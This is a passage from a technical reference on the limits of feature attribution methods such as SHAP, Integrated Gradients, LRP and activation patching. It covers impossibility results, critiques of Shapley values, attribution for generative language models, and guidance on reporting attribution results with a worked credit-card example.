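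With only one feature, completeness alone determines the score. If a user who sees a score of +3 answers "rising" with probability q, the answer is right with probability q for the first model and 1 − q for the third, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Changing the line below 2.5 changes the output at the baseline, so any score can occur with any behaviour near x = 3. The proof for several features uses a sum of single-feature functions, each of which can be handled separately because of linearity.

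The theorem does not rule out every attribution method, since the plain gradient differs across the three models, with values of 1, 0 and −1. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a few intuitive properties at once, which is a different and much broader claim. The theorem concerns the worst model in a large set, so it does not establish how often a Shapley value is misleading in practice.

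Bilodeau and colleagues analyze an average case using models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. With n = 2 and baseline values of 0.8 and −0.8 in equal numbers, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. But the proof leaves out the baseline's average, so it holds only if that average is zero. If every baseline value is 0.9, the signs differ only about 1% of the time.

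#### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They explained 20 examples per network. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature gave the higher average output, and the other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the right answers, they moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and reran the network.

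SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Part of the failure on the first task is probably due to how the researchers read the scores. They took a high score to mean that raising the feature would help, without dividing by the feature's change from the baseline. They had centred the tabular features on zero, so with an all-zero baseline about half the changes would typically be negative, and for those this reading would fail even with a linear model. IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, where the change is never negative. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every way of reading the scores.

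#### Does the theorem reach LRP?

Bilodeau and colleagues' definitions don't fit LRP neatly. With the epsilon rule, a ReLU network's bias terms absorb some relevance, so the input scores may not be complete. Dividing each nonzero input's score by that input also recovers the gradient, so the theorem can't apply. Without bias terms, the epsilon rule is complete from a zero baseline, but such networks are linear between zero and the input, so they don't meet the theorem's second assumption.

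LRP rules that distribute all the relevance among the inputs are more vulnerable to this problem. If a network has only one input, these rules give that input the whole output as its score. They therefore give x a score of 1 in any two networks that output 1 at x = 3, even if one output is rising there and the other is falling. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these rules, because their scores sum to the output instead of its change from a baseline, but the same kind of counterexample works against them.

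Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to IG on a mixture-of-experts model, because IG is not complete there. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The model can switch sub-networks along IG's path, which makes the output jump in a way that the gradients don't capture. With 200 integration steps, IG's scores typically missed the total change in output by 47%, or by 17% when Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed. The theorem may still apply, however, because its proof needs completeness only for the few simple functions that it constructs, and a mixture-of-experts model could in principle compute those without switching.

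#### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To test whether the output is sensitive to a feature, one can try many values of that feature and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most 2 for each unit of the feature, testing values 0.01 apart gives the highest and lowest outputs to within 0.01. This guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, and a useful limit is hard to obtain for large networks.

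For one feature, the check often takes less computation than KernelSHAP. Testing features together takes far more, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for ten features, about 20,000 runs would have over a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when the features change by 5%.

### "A zero score means the model ignores it"

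For an applicant with four credit cards, the Shapley value and IG are both 0, because the term is 0 at both four cards and none. But the slope at four cards is −4, the steepest in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 example in which Ruishan Liu's team took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on survival results. But a rule that helps in some combinations and harms in others could also average out to zero.

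Cancellation of this kind is central to a long-running critique of SHAP. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) define relevance logically, using abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

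*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary features, x1 and x2. The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, the output is −0.5 if x2 is 0 and 1.5 if x2 is 1. At (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees the output of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value is 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

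| Features present | None | x1 | x2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Adding x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and adding it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its score is zero. Splitting the scores by baseline row shows this cancellation. The Shapley values are (0.5, 1) against (0, 0), (−0.5, 0) against (0, 1), and both zero against the other two rows. An analyst who sees a score near zero should look at the scores for individual baseline rows before concluding anything.

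Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common such conflicts are by going through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features.

| Conflict | Functions where it happens for at least one input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% |

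These percentages are high partly because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs has a conflict. Across all the functions' inputs, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for about 10% and ranks first for about 0.16%. Trained models are also not random draws from all possible functions. But the problem can also occur with continuous features. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two continuous features and a continuous output, where the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 0.5.

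#### Is it a flaw or a different question?

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". One reply is that the scores and the logical test measure different things. In the two-feature example, the average output rises from 0.75 to 1.25 when only x2 is known. The score is misleading only if someone reads it as the effect of changing x2 for this input, where x1 is already 1.

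The critics make a good case against using Shapley values to find out what could change a prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that Shapley values don't correlate with adversarial examples, which are changed inputs that alter the prediction. In the two-feature example, changing x2 alone never alters the output, so a person who trusted the Shapley values would try changing the wrong feature.

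Logical relevance also has a weakness, because it ignores how much each feature changes the output. For the model 100x1 + x2 with binary features at (1, 1), both features are relevant if the output must stay exactly the same, but only x1 is relevant if the user tolerates a change of 1. The Shapley values with a baseline of zero, (100, 1), describe this model better than either set of relevant features.

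The critics have since kept the Shapley formula but replaced the value function, to which *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces all the flaws. The new function gives a coalition the value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the two-feature example, the scores are (1, 0). Adding a feature can never make a sufficient coalition insufficient, so positive and negative effects can't cancel, and a zero score does mean that the feature is irrelevant. But the scores no longer show how much a feature changes the output. For 100x1 + x2, they are (1/2, 1/2) with no tolerance and (1, 0) with a tolerance of 1.

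Checking whether a coalition guarantees a prediction is hard for complex models. The tool nuSHAP therefore checks only a sample of inputs, so its guarantees hold only for that sample. If the sample is a dataset in which the explained row shares no feature value with any other row, each feature looks sufficient on its own, so all features get equal scores.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's, focusing on the top five features. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, the average was 0.84 for the iris dataset, which has four features, but below 0.1 for another tabular dataset and 0 for handwritten digits. They argue that scientists should reassess the main conclusions of work that used SHAP. The comparison shows that the choice of value function can greatly change the ranking, but it can't show which ranking is better for a given purpose.

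### "This part computes the answer"

Input scores can't support a claim about what an internal component does, because networks with different internal parts can have identical input scores. Activation patching gives better evidence, but it shows only that the output depends on a component under one particular replacement. Suppose a network outputs g × s, where s holds the answer and g is a switch that is always 1 on the task. Setting g to zero makes the output zero, even though g carries no information about the answer.

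Researchers can tell the two roles apart by patching in activations from another prompt on the same task. The switch g is 1 on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, while patching s makes the network give the other prompt's answer. Correctly predicting that answer is much stronger evidence than seeing the output fall. Even then, s may only pass on a result computed by earlier components, so the researcher also needs to patch those.

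### "This feature causes the outcome in the world"

If a model predicts rain from a barometer, every method in this reference could correctly give the barometer reading all the credit for the forecast. Moving the needle by hand would change the forecast but not the weather. To support a claim about the world, a researcher needs evidence from the world, such as a randomised experiment, or observational data with defensible causal assumptions.

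Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of sentence that have appeared in published applied papers and that attribution alone doesn't support:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.
- One feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They say that all three need strong assumptions about how the data arose. The third does, but the second is about the model, so anyone who can run the model can test it without knowing anything about causes in the world. The first is ambiguous, and an author can fix it by stating what was changed in the input and how the output changed as a result.

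### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution. Its items fall into three groups:

- **The question:** the model and target, the features and any processing of the scores for display, and the baseline or background set.
- **The method:** the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that hold, and the number of samples or steps with an estimate of the error.
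- **The evidence:** a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failures that could apply.

A typical sanity check replaces the model's weights with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it gives little information about what the model learned.

One of their sample reports covers a tree model of credit risk in under 150 words, including a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so a report can be short without leaving out the details. The checklist's main gap is that it doesn't require authors to state their conclusion and the test that supports it. A study could report all ten items and still claim that a positive score means "more is better".

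#### Text that a model generates

A language model's own words become part of its input as it writes, which complicates the phrase "the features that explain the output". Nguyen proposes that authors state five things, which he calls an attribution contract:

1. The score being explained, such as a token's logit or its log-probability.
2. What stays fixed.
3. The output being explained, such as one token or a whole answer.
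4. The process that generated the text.
5. The features that can receive credit.

He tested the idea with IG on a mixture-of-experts model that answered 120 short factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the part of the answer the model had already written received 29% on average, ignoring signs. The user's question received 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. The model's earlier words may themselves have come from the question, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

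When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed and credited only the prompt, the ranking of prompt tokens correlated at 0.63 with the original. Switching the target from a token's logit to its log-probability also changed the ranking, and the two rankings correlated at 0.57. Some of these differences may be numerical error, because IG was far from completeness on this model.

Explaining one token with the answer's earlier words held fixed leaves out the prompt's influence on those words. The natural target for explaining how the prompt led to a whole answer is the answer's log-probability, which is the sum of each token's log-probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. A test of that explanation should change only the prompt and rescore the original answer, since generating a new answer would test something else.

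Choosing a test that fits the question also helps avoid rejecting useful scores. Although IG did not satisfy completeness, its rankings beat random rankings for 91% of tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests.

#### Two write-ups of one result

The applicant with three credit cards shows how much the wording matters. A poor write-up might read:

> SHAP gives credit cards a score of +3, so they were an important cause of this applicant's approval. Applicants can improve their chances by opening more cards.

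The first sentence omits the target and the baseline, and its word "cause" could refer to the model or to the world. The second gives advice that would lower the applicant's output. A sound write-up of the same result takes only a few more lines:

> The applicant's three credit cards raise the model's logit for approval by 3 compared with having none, with all other entries unchanged. This figure is an exact Shapley value with a baseline of zero cards, and Integrated Gradients gives the same result. It does not show the effect of opening another card. When we reran the model, changing from three cards to two raised the logit by 1, and changing from three to four lowered it by 3. We did not study whether the number of cards affects repayment.
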